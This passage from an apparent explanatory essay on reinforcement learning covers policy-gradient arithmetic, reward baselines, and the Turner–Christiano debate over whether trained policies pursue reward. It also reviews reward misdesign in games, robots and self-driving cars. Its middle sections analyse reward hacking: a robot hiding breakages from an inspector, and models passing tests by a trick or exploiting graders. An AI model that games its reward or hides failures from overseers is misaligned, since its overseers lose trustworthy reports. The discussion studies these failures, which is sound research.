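A policy with three actions shows the effect. Each action has an adjustable score, z, and the policy turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^z for each action by the total for all three. If the scores start at 0, each action has a probability of 1/3. For a softmax, the change that makes action A more probable is 1 − π(A) for A's own score, and minus the other action's probability for each of the others. With a step size of 1, a single reward or penalty has these effects:

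| Event | Scores for A, B, C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Policy tries A and earns +1 | 2/3, −1/3, −1/3 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Policy tries B and earns −1 | 1/3, −2/3, 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |

The reward makes the successful action much more likely. The penalty makes B less likely, but it also raises the probabilities of A and C equally, even though the policy has tried neither. If C also breaks the vase, the policy will learn this only by trying it.

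### Advantages and equal scores

With raw rewards, this update can favour the wrong choice. Suppose a policy is equally likely to choose A, B or C, which earn 10, 11 and 12 points respectively. If it tries A first, the update raises A's score by 10 × 2/3, or about 6.7, even though A is the worst choice. Over many attempts at these probabilities, the average change is correct, at −1/3 for A, 0 for B and +1/3 for C, but it takes a lot of experience for such large errors to cancel.

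Engineers therefore subtract a baseline, such as the return they expect from the current policy in that state, and call the difference the advantage. In the example the baseline is 11, so the advantage is −1 for A, 0 for B and +1 for C. Subtracting a baseline does not change the average update if the baseline does not depend on the action. This is because the action probabilities always sum to 1, so ∇log π averages to zero under the policy, and multiplying it by a constant still gives an average of zero.

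As a result, a score that designers intend as a reward can act as a penalty, as ten points would if the policy usually earns eleven. When each attempt receives one final score, giving 1 for success and 0 for failure produces exactly the same advantages as giving 0 for success and −1 for failure. Adding a fixed reward to every step is different, because it can make a longer episode worth more than a shorter one.

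For language models, engineers often use the average score of several attempts at the same task as the baseline. If two of eight attempts at a programming problem pass the tests and earn 1, the average is 0.25. Each successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.75, and each failed one has −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight pass, every advantage is 0 and the reward produces no update. So if a model has learned to pass every time by the same trick, the reward no longer reinforces the trick, but doesn't discourage it either.

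### Where deep learning leaves the theorems

Neural networks make it impossible to meet the conditions for Q-learning's guarantee. Even a camera with 10 by 10 pixels, each either black or white, can produce about 10³⁰ different pictures, and no robot can try every action in response to each of them. A network uses the same adjustable values for many situations, which lets it respond sensibly to pictures that weren't in its training. But learning about one situation also changes its behaviour in others.

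Some weaker guarantees remain. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, explain that a standard method of predicting returns converges with bounded error when the predictor is linear. With a non-linear predictor, such as a neural network, the predictions can grow without limit. Under standard assumptions, a policy updated using accurate estimates of the true gradient moves towards a point where small changes no longer help, but this may not be the best policy. A robot that has learned to stand still may be at such a point, because small changes to its movements mostly cause breakages.

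In practice, engineers also follow inaccurate estimates of the gradient. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots to walk and hop using PPO and TRPO, two popular algorithms that limit how far the policy moves at each update. They compared the direction estimated from about 2,000 state-action pairs, a typical number for one update, with the direction calculated from ten million pairs. The match was poor, especially on the hardest task and later in training. Sometimes the two directions were uncorrelated or even negatively correlated, although the robots kept improving.

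The network that predicted returns was also wrong by about 50% on one walking task, even though it fitted its training targets well. Even so, policies trained without any baseline earned nearly ten times less reward. Both algorithms optimise a substitute for the true return, calculated from the previous policy's data. As training went on, steps that improved the substitute often lowered the true reward. For PPO this happened even with far larger samples.

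Weak estimates can still add up to progress. Suppose the right direction stays the same, each step has a correlation of 0.1 with it, and the errors are independent. After 400 steps, the policy has moved 40 step lengths in the right direction and drifted about 20 in random ones. This may partly explain why the algorithms succeed, but Ilyas and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear. In a 2020 companion paper, Engstrom and colleagues traced most of PPO's lead over TRPO to details of the code, such as how it rescales rewards, rather than to the idea that distinguishes the two algorithms.

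If a reward at step *t* is discounted by γ^t, the correct gradient must also multiply the update for the action at that step by γ^t. Most programs leave this factor out. With γ = 0.99, it would reduce the weight of an action at step 500 to less than 1%, so the agent would learn very little from the later parts of an episode. Nota and Thomas proved that the usual update, which omits the factor, need not be the gradient of any function.

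Their proof uses the fact that, on any smooth landscape, the northward slope changes as one walks east at the same rate as the eastward slope changes as one walks north. They constructed a task with two decisions in which the usual update breaks this rule whenever γ is below 1, so the algorithm is not following the slope of any quantity in that task.

They also found a case in which exact updates lead to the worst possible policy. One adjustable value controls the choice between two actions in every state, and γ is 0, so each update counts only the immediate reward. Always choosing the better action earns 1, then loses 2, then earns 100. Always choosing the other loses 1, then earns 2, then loses 100. The actions differ by 2 points at the start and by 4 points, in the opposite direction, at the next step. The larger difference determines the direction of the updates, so training approaches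 a policy that totals −99 instead of +99. That policy is also the worst for a designer who cares only about the first reward.

This example is artificial, although Nota and Thomas say similar ones exist with γ of 0.99 or higher. In an October 2026 revision, they specify that the proof covers the plain update, not complete algorithms such as PPO. The problem disappears without discounting, or when an episode has only one step, as when an engineer treats a model's whole answer as a single action. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) suggests a milder view of the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted return. Researchers have traditionally defended that bias on the grounds that it makes the estimates less noisy.

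The gap between theory and code is some of the best support for Turner's inheritance objection. Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind eight algorithms in a popular software library. All eight algorithms left out the factor, but only one paper said so, and two made false statements about the gradient. Researchers seem to have often repeated the theory they had learned without checking that it described their programs. But the programs worked in practice, and engineers could measure that, so the case for deep reinforcement learning has to rest much more on such measurements than on the theorems.

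### Is reward the policy's goal?

Turner compares reward to a chisel, and also claims that a trained policy will probably not have reward as its main goal. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward to finishing the task when it can have only one. A rubbish-collecting robot of this kind would rather have a higher score than a clean room.

The REINFORCE update supports the comparison of reward to a chisel, because the return multiplies a change to the network, and the network need not receive or represent the return. This does not establish what the network learns to pursue.

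Turner's argument about goals uses a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in the bin. Later the robot learns that the button causes the training updates. Turner doubts that it would then want to seize the button, because training has strengthened the computations that recognise rubbish and move it to the bin, and the robot has not been rewarded for aiming at the button. A robot that understood its training might even avoid the button, since pressing it would make the robot care about buttons and neglect the rubbish.

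He argues that it doesn't help either to say that training selects for high reward, because it selects equally for anything that always accompanies high reward, such as binning white paper. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success and produced people with many other aims.

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, replied that Turner's argument underrates selection. A policy that chooses whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that just tries to complete the task, because without extraordinary care the reward won't match the task perfectly. Christiano thinks a higher score is a strong initial reason to expect training to find the policy that earns it, though he agrees that this is not a theorem. He also doubts the comparison with people, because much more goes on in human brains than learning from reward, and because people do have a fairly strong desire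 for healthy grandchildren.

Suppose an inspector scores the office robot but misses broken objects hidden behind a curtain. In nine rooms out of ten nothing breaks, and a tidy policy and a reward-seeking policy both score 7. In the tenth room an object breaks. The tidy policy leaves it in view and loses 10 points, ending with −3, while the reward-seeking policy hides it and still scores 7. The tidy policy therefore averages 6 and the reward-seeking policy averages 7, so training favours the reward-seeking policy. With a perfect inspector, hiding the object would not help, and the two policies would have the same average.

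The calculation assumes that training can compare both policies. If the robot never hides anything during training, no update can strengthen hiding. Turner's point about exploration is strongest in this case. If a policy chooses evenly among three actions, its chance of producing one particular sequence of 300 actions is about 1 in 10¹⁴³, however large the reward at the end. Hiding a broken cup, though, takes only a few movements, and a capable robot might work out that doing so would increase its reward.

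*Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* argues in its appendices that the burden of proof is on those who share Turner's view. It says that anyone who expects a powerful model not to do whatever scores best in training is claiming to know a specific way that training consistently falls short, and that researchers should be able to predict such shortfalls many times before people rely on them. That is a reasonable demand for a safety case, but the prediction that training will find the highest-scoring policy is also a claim about how training works, and the results of Ilyas and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about it.

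Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, objects that REINFORCE can produce a network that plans to maximise reward, even if the algorithm itself contains no such plan. He describes a game with two levers, in which the left one gives more reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If someone then swaps the rewards, it keeps pulling left until further training slowly changes it. A recurrent network, which has a memory, receives the history of its rewards and trains through many swaps. After a swap, it pulls the worse lever a few times and then changes levers, without any change to its parameters.

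Such a network behaves as if it had calculated the odds that the levers have swapped. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 70% of the time and the bad one 30%. Each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. If the odds start at 1 to 50, four failures in a row bring them to about 0.6 to 1 and a fifth to about 1.4 to 1, so switching becomes the better choice after five.

The example shows that policy-gradient methods can produce policies that pursue reward. Turner does not quite deny this, since he writes in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward can be an agent's target. The game does not show that the network would prefer reward to a finished task, because pulling the better lever is the whole task.

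Turner's view is harder to defend for model-based systems, which predict the results of possible actions and choose among them. In 2023 he added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which train systems to act without such predictions, although he suspects its main lessons apply more widely. Branwen's example of a model-based system is AlphaZero, which plays board games by combining a neural network with a search through future moves. He argues that enough search corrects for errors in the network's judgements, so the program chooses whatever leads to the reward for winning. Such programs will give up pieces or territory to make a narrow win safer, because their reward depends on winning and not on the margin.

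Turner replies that such a program might still be aiming at winning, or at something else that went with reward in training, rather than at the reward signal itself. Winning and reward always coincide in chess, so the program's play can't show which of them it is aiming at. But if engineers built an office robot that predicted its own reward and chose the plan with the highest prediction, they would have made reward its goal by design, and a faulty bin sensor would be enough to make it keep emptying and refilling the bin.

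### What each view predicts

The disagreement is easiest to see in cases where the task and the score separate:

| Case | Turner's account | Christiano's and Branwen's replies |
|---|---|---|
| The score always matched the task in training, then the robot finds the scoring button | It probably goes on clearing rubbish | A robot that plans for reward presses the button, though training gave no special advantage to such a robot |
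| The inspector sometimes missed hidden breakages, and the robot tried hiding them | It hides breakages in similar situations, and other behaviour depends on what else the updates strengthened | It may learn the general rule of doing whatever earns reward |
| The robot receives its past scores and the scoring rule changes after training | A habit of clearing rubbish can persist | It may follow the new rule without any retraining |

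Turner and Christiano disagree less than the title of Turner's essay suggests. Christiano agrees that learned policies probably do not purely optimise anything and that training will not find the best possible policy. Turner still finds it useful to ask which policies selection would favour, mainly to think of possible failures. Both accept that if a policy tries a trick during training and is rewarded for it, the trick becomes more common.

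Turner has also changed his view on one important point. In 2022 he asked why a robot early in training would think about reward at all, any more than about the colour of the walls. In 2025 he wrote that he had not appreciated how a language model's earlier training on text could supply such thoughts from the start, and that RLHF may well reinforce them. He now regards the question as empirical. A language model may have been trained on thousands of descriptions of tests, graders and people who cheat them before it receives its first reward, so Christiano's argument applies to it more directly than to a robot that has never thought of the button.

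The disagreement matters to designers because it affects how much harm they should expect from an occasional wrong score. On Turner's account, the harm depends mainly on what the system was doing when it received the score, so the system may learn only a narrow bad habit from a rare mistake. If Christiano is right, even rare mistakes favour a system that works out what the inspector will miss, and a more capable system will be better at this.

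## The record in games, robots and physical control

Engineers have used rewards to train programs that beat champions at board games and drone racing, and one that controls the plasma in an experimental fusion device. The rewards varied in how closely they matched what the designers wanted. AlphaZero earned points only for the result of a game, while OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, also earned points for collecting gold. The table lists eight well-known results, roughly from the closest match to the loosest.

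| System | Result | What earned reward or penalty | Match with the intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-Gammon (backgammon, early 1990s) | Lost to a former world champion by one point over 40 games | The final result, with double wins counted separately | Exact |
| AlphaZero (chess, shogi and Go, 2017–18) | Beat the chess program Stockfish by 155 wins to 6, with 839 draws | +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Exact |
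| Robot arms at Berkeley (2025) | Near-perfect success at precise assembly tasks | A point when an image classifier detects success | Close, if the classifier is right |
| Tokamak control (2022) | Held real plasma in several difficult shapes | Closeness to target shape, position and current | Close |
| DQN (49 Atari games, 2015) | At least 75% of a professional tester's score in 29 games | Changes in the game score, limited to between −1 and +1 | Ignores how many points each event is worth |
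| Swift (drone racing, 2023) | Won 15 of 25 races against three human champions | Progress and a clear view of the next gate; penalties for crashes and jerky commands | Indirect |
| Gran Turismo Sophy (simulated car racing, 2022) | Beat a team of top human drivers by 104 points to 52 | Progress and overtaking; penalties for collisions and leaving the track | Indirect |
| OpenAI Five (Dota 2, 2019) | Beat the world champions 2–0 | Winning, plus gold, experience, health, buildings and more | Indirect, with many added terms |

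### Why board games are the easiest case

In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Gerald Tesauro, who wrote the backgammon program TD-Gammon, explains that board games are appealing because expert play is very complex, yet the rules define exactly who has won and a computer can easily simulate the games. His program got its only reward at the end of each game. An MIT lecture note, *TD-Gammon*, simplifies this reward to +100 for a win and −100 for a loss. Tesauro's program also distinguished ordinary wins from gammons, which count double, so it could learn when to risk an ordinary win for a gammon.

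AlphaZero started with the rules of the game and random moves. Its expected return was the probability of winning minus the probability of losing, which ranks policies the same way as tournament scoring that counts a draw as half a win. Its designers did not have to assign point values to chess pieces such as the knight.

A simulated chessboard also has no friction or faulty sensors, so a program that plays well in training can play people without further adjustment. Self-play gives the program an evenly matched opponent throughout training. A beginner that played only against a champion would lose every game and learn nothing from the reward, because every attempt would score the same. Against a copy of itself, it wins about half the time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) lists self-play, almost unlimited experience and a reward that is hard to game among the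 features that make learning easier. Irpan, who worked on reinforcement learning at Google Brain, writes mostly about problems that lack these features.

Even in board games, success depends on more than the reward. AlphaZero also relies on searching through future moves. Other researchers later trained a backgammon network by hill-climbing, a much cruder method that makes random changes to a network and keeps those that help it win. They suspected that Tesauro's success owed more to backgammon itself and to self-play than to his learning algorithm. But hill-climbing also favoured whatever won, so their result casts more doubt on the importance of Tesauro's algorithm than on rewarding wins.

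### Rewards for things that lead to success

DeepMind based DQN's reward on the score in each Atari game. Some games give out single points and others thousands, and DeepMind wanted DQN to learn all of them with the same settings, so it capped each gain at +1 and each loss at −1. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a dot worth 10 points and eating a ghost worth 200 earned the same reward. DQN was therefore learning to score often, which usually produces a high score but is a slightly different goal.

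DQN also needed a lot of practice. Irpan reports that an improved version from 2017 took 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to match typical human performance on games that most people pick up in minutes. By 2020, another DeepMind program had passed the human benchmark in all 57 games in the standard set.

In Dota 2, two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. One game involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 80 moves in chess, so rewarding only a win would give very little guidance. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added rewards for things that good players try to do, and report that these rewards were important for successful training.

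Winning was worth 5 points. Killing an enemy hero brought gold and experience, which earned points of their own, so the designers added a penalty of 0.6 to reduce the total reward for a kill. They also subtracted the opposing team's rewards from each team's own, so that two copies of the program could not both gain by collecting gold without fighting.

After beating the Dota 2 world champions, OpenAI Five lost 42 of 7,257 games against the public, who were free to look for weaknesses. OpenAI gives its win rate as 99.4%, which counts as wins 3,140 games that the human players abandoned. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. It played a restricted version of the game, with 17 of the 117 heroes, and followed hand-written rules for some decisions, such as what order to buy items in.

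Swift's designers, at the University of Zurich, wanted a fast drone and rewarded it for getting closer to the next gate. Total progress over a lap is about the same at any speed, but the reward still favours speed because discounting makes early progress worth more and because a faster drone passes more gates in a training episode of limited length. They also rewarded Swift for keeping the next gate in view of its camera. This isn't the aim of a race, but a drone that loses sight of the gate is likely to crash.

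The tokamak and the robot arms show that fairly direct rewards can also work outside games. A tokamak uses magnets to hold very hot plasma in place. DeepMind and Swiss physicists trained a controller in simulation to keep the plasma close to a chosen shape, position and current, then used it on the real machine without further training. The reward was close to the intended outcome because it was based on the targets the physicists had asked for. However, it also included terms to keep the controller away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly.

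The Berkeley team trained its robot arms on real objects for one to two and a half hours per task. A classifier used camera images to give the robot a point if it had, for example, put a computer part correctly into its slot. The reward could be this simple partly because people also provided demonstrations and corrected the robot as it practised, so it did not have to find success by chance.

### How designers arrive at a reward

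Designers often publish their final reward without explaining how they found it. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on self-driving cars in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* and examined ten of them closely, often writing to the researchers for missing details. They compared how each reward would score a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination with how it would score a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards that allowed the comparison gave the car that crashed a higher score.

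In a later talk, Knox gives the example of a car that earns 1 point for each stretch of progress and loses 1 for a crash. If it completes four stretches and then crashes, it ends with 3 points, while a parked car ends with 0.

The two rewards that passed this test still tolerated a great many crashes. To see how that can happen, suppose arriving earns 10 points, crashing loses 50 and staying parked earns 0. A car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car. For the reward to favour parking over a car that crashes once in a million trips, the penalty would have to exceed about 10 million. Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates that the nine rewards would accept with rough estimates for human drivers. Even the strictest would approve of a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United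 States. (One of the nine was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.)

These figures describe the rewards and are less informative about how the trained cars drove. A reward can rank a crash above a parked car but safe arrival above both, so a sufficiently good driver would still get the most reward by arriving safely. Ranking the crash too high matters when the car can't yet drive safely, or when it can gain time by taking risks. Mild penalties also have a practical purpose, because a beginner that loses millions of points per crash may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the driving improves.

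Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, watched 30 people design rewards for a much simpler task. A simulated creature moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. But it can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues call the participants experts, although 29 were students with research experience or advanced coursework in the subject.

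For 53% of the participants, the final reward favoured the wrong behaviour when the food and water were as far apart as possible. One participant reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and worst to be both:

| State of the creature | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Neither hungry nor thirsty | 1 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty but not hungry | −0.35 |
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |

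Suppose the food is nine steps from the water. The walk to the food earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 points, about ten steps of eating earn 10, and the thirsty walk back loses about 9. The round trip earns about 3.7 points in 28 steps, if the creature doesn't become thirsty on the way to the food. Drinking at the water earns up to 8.4 points in the same time, so the best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat.

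This participant rewarded good states and penalised bad ones in the obvious way, but mistakenly scored each state without considering how the scores would add up. Booth and colleagues found that 83% of the participants rated states by how good they seemed, while only 30% noted that rewards accumulate. A reward of 1 point for each step without hunger would have been enough, since all the available algorithms could learn from it, yet every participant except one added something else. The study therefore gives some support to rewarding the final outcome, but suggests that it is risky to reward everything that seems good along the way.

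### Revising the reward until the behaviour looks right

Irpan retells a story he heard at a talk, in which a researcher wanted a simulated robot hand to hammer in a nail and rewarded it for how far the nail went in. The robot punched the nail with its limbs. The researcher added a reward for picking up the hammer, and the robot picked it up and threw it at the nail. Revising a reward in this way is typical. All eight teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had designed their rewards by trial and error, as had most of the practitioners in Booth's survey.

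The racing program Gran Turismo Sophy lost its first team event against human drivers in July 2021 by 86 points to 70. Its developers then enlarged the network, changed how they trained it and adjusted some of the rewards before it won in October. The win is good evidence that they could produce an excellent racing program after seeing an earlier version lose, but much weaker evidence that their first set of rewards would have been enough.

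Revising rewards can make a project very likely to succeed even if most of the rewards its designers write are bad. Suppose each reward that a team writes has a 20% chance of producing the intended behaviour. The chance that at least one of ten attempts works is then 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%.

This assumes that the team can recognise a bad policy. Suppose instead that one bad policy in ten looks fine in tests. Of 100 rewards, 20 then produce good policies and 8 produce bad policies that pass. A reward that survives testing has a 20/28, or 71%, chance of being good, up from 20% before testing, but testing cannot remove failures that testers don't notice. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, and they suspect that the designers had already found such loopholes and changed the rewards.

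Revising a reward works best if someone looks at the behaviour as well as the score. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), language models wrote and revised the rewards. Nine simulated humanoids scored highly at walking or crawling, but both human raters judged that all nine moved unnaturally.

A reward that designers have revised for one training setup may also fail in another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards on the hungry creature with different discount factors, and the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost uncorrelated (0.07). Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in at least the easy layouts, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues think these participants had fitted their rewards too closely to their own setups. But the test did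 not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, and their final choices may well have been best with those.

Some successes needed little revision of the reward. AlphaZero's reward had almost nothing to adjust. Berner and colleagues say they wrote the Dota 2 reward once, using their knowledge of the game, and that it worked fairly well with minor changes. They also list the reward among the things that changed during ten months of training, but those changes fell far short of rewriting it until the program behaved as intended. People who understand a task well can sometimes write a good reward at the first attempt.

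### Lucky runs and missing failures

Even with a good reward, training can succeed or fail by chance. Training involves many random choices, such as the network's starting values, and a number called the seed determines them all. Irpan trained a program to balance a simulated pendulum, one of the easiest standard tasks, with a reward that rose steadily as the pendulum approached the vertical. He ran the training ten times, changing only the seed. Three runs failed, and he writes that this failure rate "counts as working".

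*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) reports similar variation on a simulated running task. The researchers ran one algorithm ten times with identical settings and split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed so much that they appeared, in a statistical test, to come from different distributions. Irpan points out that producing such a contrast takes careful selection, but the researchers also found that published papers sometimes reported only the best few of many runs. In Irpan's pendulum experiment, where 70% of runs succeeded, reporting only the best five of ten would give a success rate of 100%.

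A small number of runs can hide failures even when nobody chooses which runs to report. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer. If 30% of runs fail, a paper with five runs has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of having no failures to report.

Details of the code also mattered. On the running task, Henderson and colleagues tested three implementations of the TRPO algorithm with the same size of network, and their average scores were about 1,900, 800 and 200. They also multiplied every reward by a constant, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged, but another algorithm failed to learn when the constant was below 0.01. A designer who saw this failure might wrongly blame the choice of what to reward instead of the scale of the rewards.

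An engineer who needs only one working policy can usually get around unlucky seeds by training several times, testing the resulting policies and keeping the best. If 30% of runs fail independently, the chance that five runs all fail is about 0.2%. Repeating the training helps much less when the reward is faulty, because the policy that exploits the fault most successfully may have the highest score.

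Failures are also less likely to be published. Irpan writes that researchers run into negative results more often than positive ones but find it much easier to write a story around a positive result. If he is right, anyone who judges the practice by published work will overestimate how often it succeeds.

### What has improved since 2018

Tessler's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* replied to Irpan two years later. He claimed that researchers had tackled most of the problems, and cited methods that learn from less experience, methods that learn from people's preferences, and policies that cope with unfamiliar situations. Robotics has partly supported his optimism. In 2018 Irpan cited Boston Dynamics as a leading robotics company that relied on classical control, but the company has since adopted reinforcement learning for its four-legged robot Spot. The Berkeley robots also took a couple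 of hours to learn tasks that would have been very difficult for the systems Irpan described.

Standards for experiments have improved too. Researchers can now repeat a particular training run exactly, but they still can't count on another random seed to work as well. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence" and tells readers to run several and save the settings for each. *GzDRL* (2026) describes a simulator in which five training runs on a hovering task had matching learning curves when they used the same seed. With five different seeds, the results varied widely.

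Progress on designing rewards seems slower. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that researchers on self-driving cars still pay too little attention to reward design. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) gives designers a way to measure whether a reward ranks outcomes as a person would. This could reveal, before training starts, that a reward favours crashing. The check depends on people stating their preferences accurately.

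### How often it works, and compared with what

A program that beats world champions proves that rewards can produce the intended behaviour in a very hard task. To estimate how often they do, we would need to know how many projects people started, and nobody has counted. The eight successes in the table above could have come from ten attempts or a thousand. The nearest thing to an overall figure is one researcher's guess from 2018. When people asked Irpan whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he said no, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. His guess covered every reason a project might fail, including the difficulty of gathering enough experience, so it is little help in estimating how often the reward caused the failure.

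Comparisons between reinforcement learning and other methods are mixed. Irpan's rule of thumb in 2018 was that methods designed for a particular problem almost always work faster and better than reinforcement learning. He noted that a standard search method easily beat DQN at Atari games, though the search could use the game's own software to see what each move would do. Results in robotics have since been more favourable to reinforcement learning. The Berkeley system succeeded about twice as often, on average, as robots that learned by imitation. In 2023 researchers in Zurich found that reinforcement learning flew racing drones faster than optimal control did. They thought the main reason was that their optimal controller followed a path planned in advance, while reinforcement learning could optimise progress through the gates directly.

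These comparisons are between reinforcement learning and other ways of building a controller. A robot trained by reinforcement learning that beats one trained by imitation might have done even better with different rewards, or almost as well with much cruder ones. To find out, researchers have to keep the task and learning algorithm the same and change only the reward.

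## Experiments comparing different rewards for the same goal

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, compared different rewards for simulated creatures. They chose a measure of success, trained the same learning algorithm with thousands of different rewards, and measured how much success each one produced. At least one other reward produced more success than rewarding success alone.

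### The optimal reward problem

In the standard theory, the reward defines the goal. Singh and colleagues separated the two. The designer has a measure of success, F, which they call fitness because they were thinking of evolution. The learner has a reward, r, which only its learning algorithm uses. The optimal reward is the one that leads to the most fitness when the learner trains on it:

r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

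Here *h* is the learner's whole history, including its early mistakes, and E is the average over chance events and over the environments it might face. Argmax means the *r* that makes this average largest. Finding r* is called the optimal reward problem, which is also the title of Sorg's doctoral thesis (2011).

Their main example is an earlier version of the task that Booth's participants attempted, in which a creature can eat only when it is not thirsty. The creature lives for 75,000 steps in a grid of 36 squares. Each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness, and drinking adds nothing. It learns by Q-learning, keeping an estimate for each of six actions in each combination of location, hunger and thirst, or 864 estimates.

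Suppose first that the reward equals the fitness, with 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise. A newborn creature's estimates are all close to 0. When it first drinks, it earns 0, so it learns nothing good about water. To earn its first point, it has to drink, reach the food before it becomes thirsty again, and eat. If the walk takes nine steps and thirst returns with a probability of 10% at each step, even a creature that walks straight to the food arrives in time on only 39% of its trips (0.9⁹). After a success, Q-learning raises the estimate for eating. Later successes raise the estimates for the earlier steps, one by one back along the path, so the creature needs many successful trips before it learns that water is worth visiting.

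Suppose the reward is −0.05 when the creature is both hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 when it is only hungry. Drinking then brings an immediate improvement of 0.04, so the creature can learn to drink long before it has learned the way to the food. The small penalties also make it explore, because the estimated value of each fruitless action falls below 0 and the creature next tries actions it hasn't tried, which now look better. A reward that is never negative cannot have this effect, and Singh and colleagues think this is why the plain reward did very poorly.

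They tried 3,240 rewards. The two values above come from the best one, which also gave 0.5 or 1 for a step without hunger, depending on thirst. Every reward that beat the best hunger-only reward included a penalty for thirst, and a difference of 0.04 between the two values worked best. When the difference was much larger, creatures drank so often that they did not eat enough. At 0.04, eating still earns far more than staying near water. The 28-step round trip from the earlier example earns about −0.09 + 5 − 0.45 = 4.5 points, while 28 steps beside the water earn −0.28 at best.

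The comparison was fair to the plain reward in one important way, because each reward was tested with the learning settings that suited it best. But the result depends on the learning algorithm, since the same plain reward was enough for every algorithm Booth's participants could choose. A designer whose plain reward fails could therefore change either the reward or the algorithm.

In a second experiment, creatures lived with two boxes for 10,000 steps before food appeared in them. During this time, they could learn nothing from a reward for eating. The best of more than 54,000 rewards gave hungry creatures slightly more for opening a box than for doing anything else, so they learned to open boxes. When the food arrived, these creatures could eat immediately, while creatures rewarded only for eating still had to learn how.

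### When a better learner needs no special reward

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, write that researchers seldom ask whether an agent's goals should match its designer's, which supports Turner's suspicion that the field took the answer for granted. They propose that a different reward helps when it makes up for a limit in the agent, and that an agent without limits would gain nothing from it.

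Their clearest test used a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. After each meal, a new worm appears at the end of another corridor. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and it may need to look eight steps ahead to see a meal. If it looks less far ahead, a reward for eating often gives it no reason to prefer one direction to another.

Sorg and colleagues added a reward for doing things the bird had not done recently in the same place. If *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took an action there, the bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/*c*, so an action repeated on the next step earns nothing and one repeated after ten steps earns 90% of the maximum. The bonus made the bird search the corridors systematically. In some cases it helped as much as letting the bird look two steps further ahead. Once the bird could look eight or more steps ahead, no reward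 did better than rewarding only eating.

Other experiments gave the bird unlimited foresight but poor information. In one, it could not see a worm until it stood on the same square. In another, it could not tell two places in a dark room apart. In a third, a fan blew it away from the worm, and it could not model the fan's effect correctly. The table gives the results as worms eaten per 1,000 steps.

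| Limit | Random movement | Reward for eating only | Best reward found | Strongest comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot see distant worms | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Cannot tell places apart in the dark | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
| Cannot model the wind | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first row, the bird rewarded only for the designer's goal did far worse than one moving at random, probably because it followed plans from a model that could not predict where the food was. The best reward gave much more weight to novelty than to eating. The strongest agent in that row kept track of where it had already searched and ate about 50% more worms than the bird with the best reward. The novelty bonus partly substituted for memory, so it gave the bird information as well as different incentives.

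Sorg and colleagues designed these environments to expose particular limits, so the large differences do not show how much an ordinary project would gain. They also tested a standard textbook task in which a two-jointed arm swings its tip above a line. The usual reward is −1 per step until it succeeds. Adding a reward for the height of the tip helped at every level of detail in the learner's estimates except the crudest. The rewards for the dark room and the wind worked almost as well when the researchers swapped them, which suggests that a good reward need not be specific to one environment.

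### Mistaking progress for success

A search tests each reward against the designer's goal, but a designer who adds rewards by intuition may skip that test. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) wanted a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a target. To guide it there, they rewarded it for getting closer, but it learned to ride in circles.

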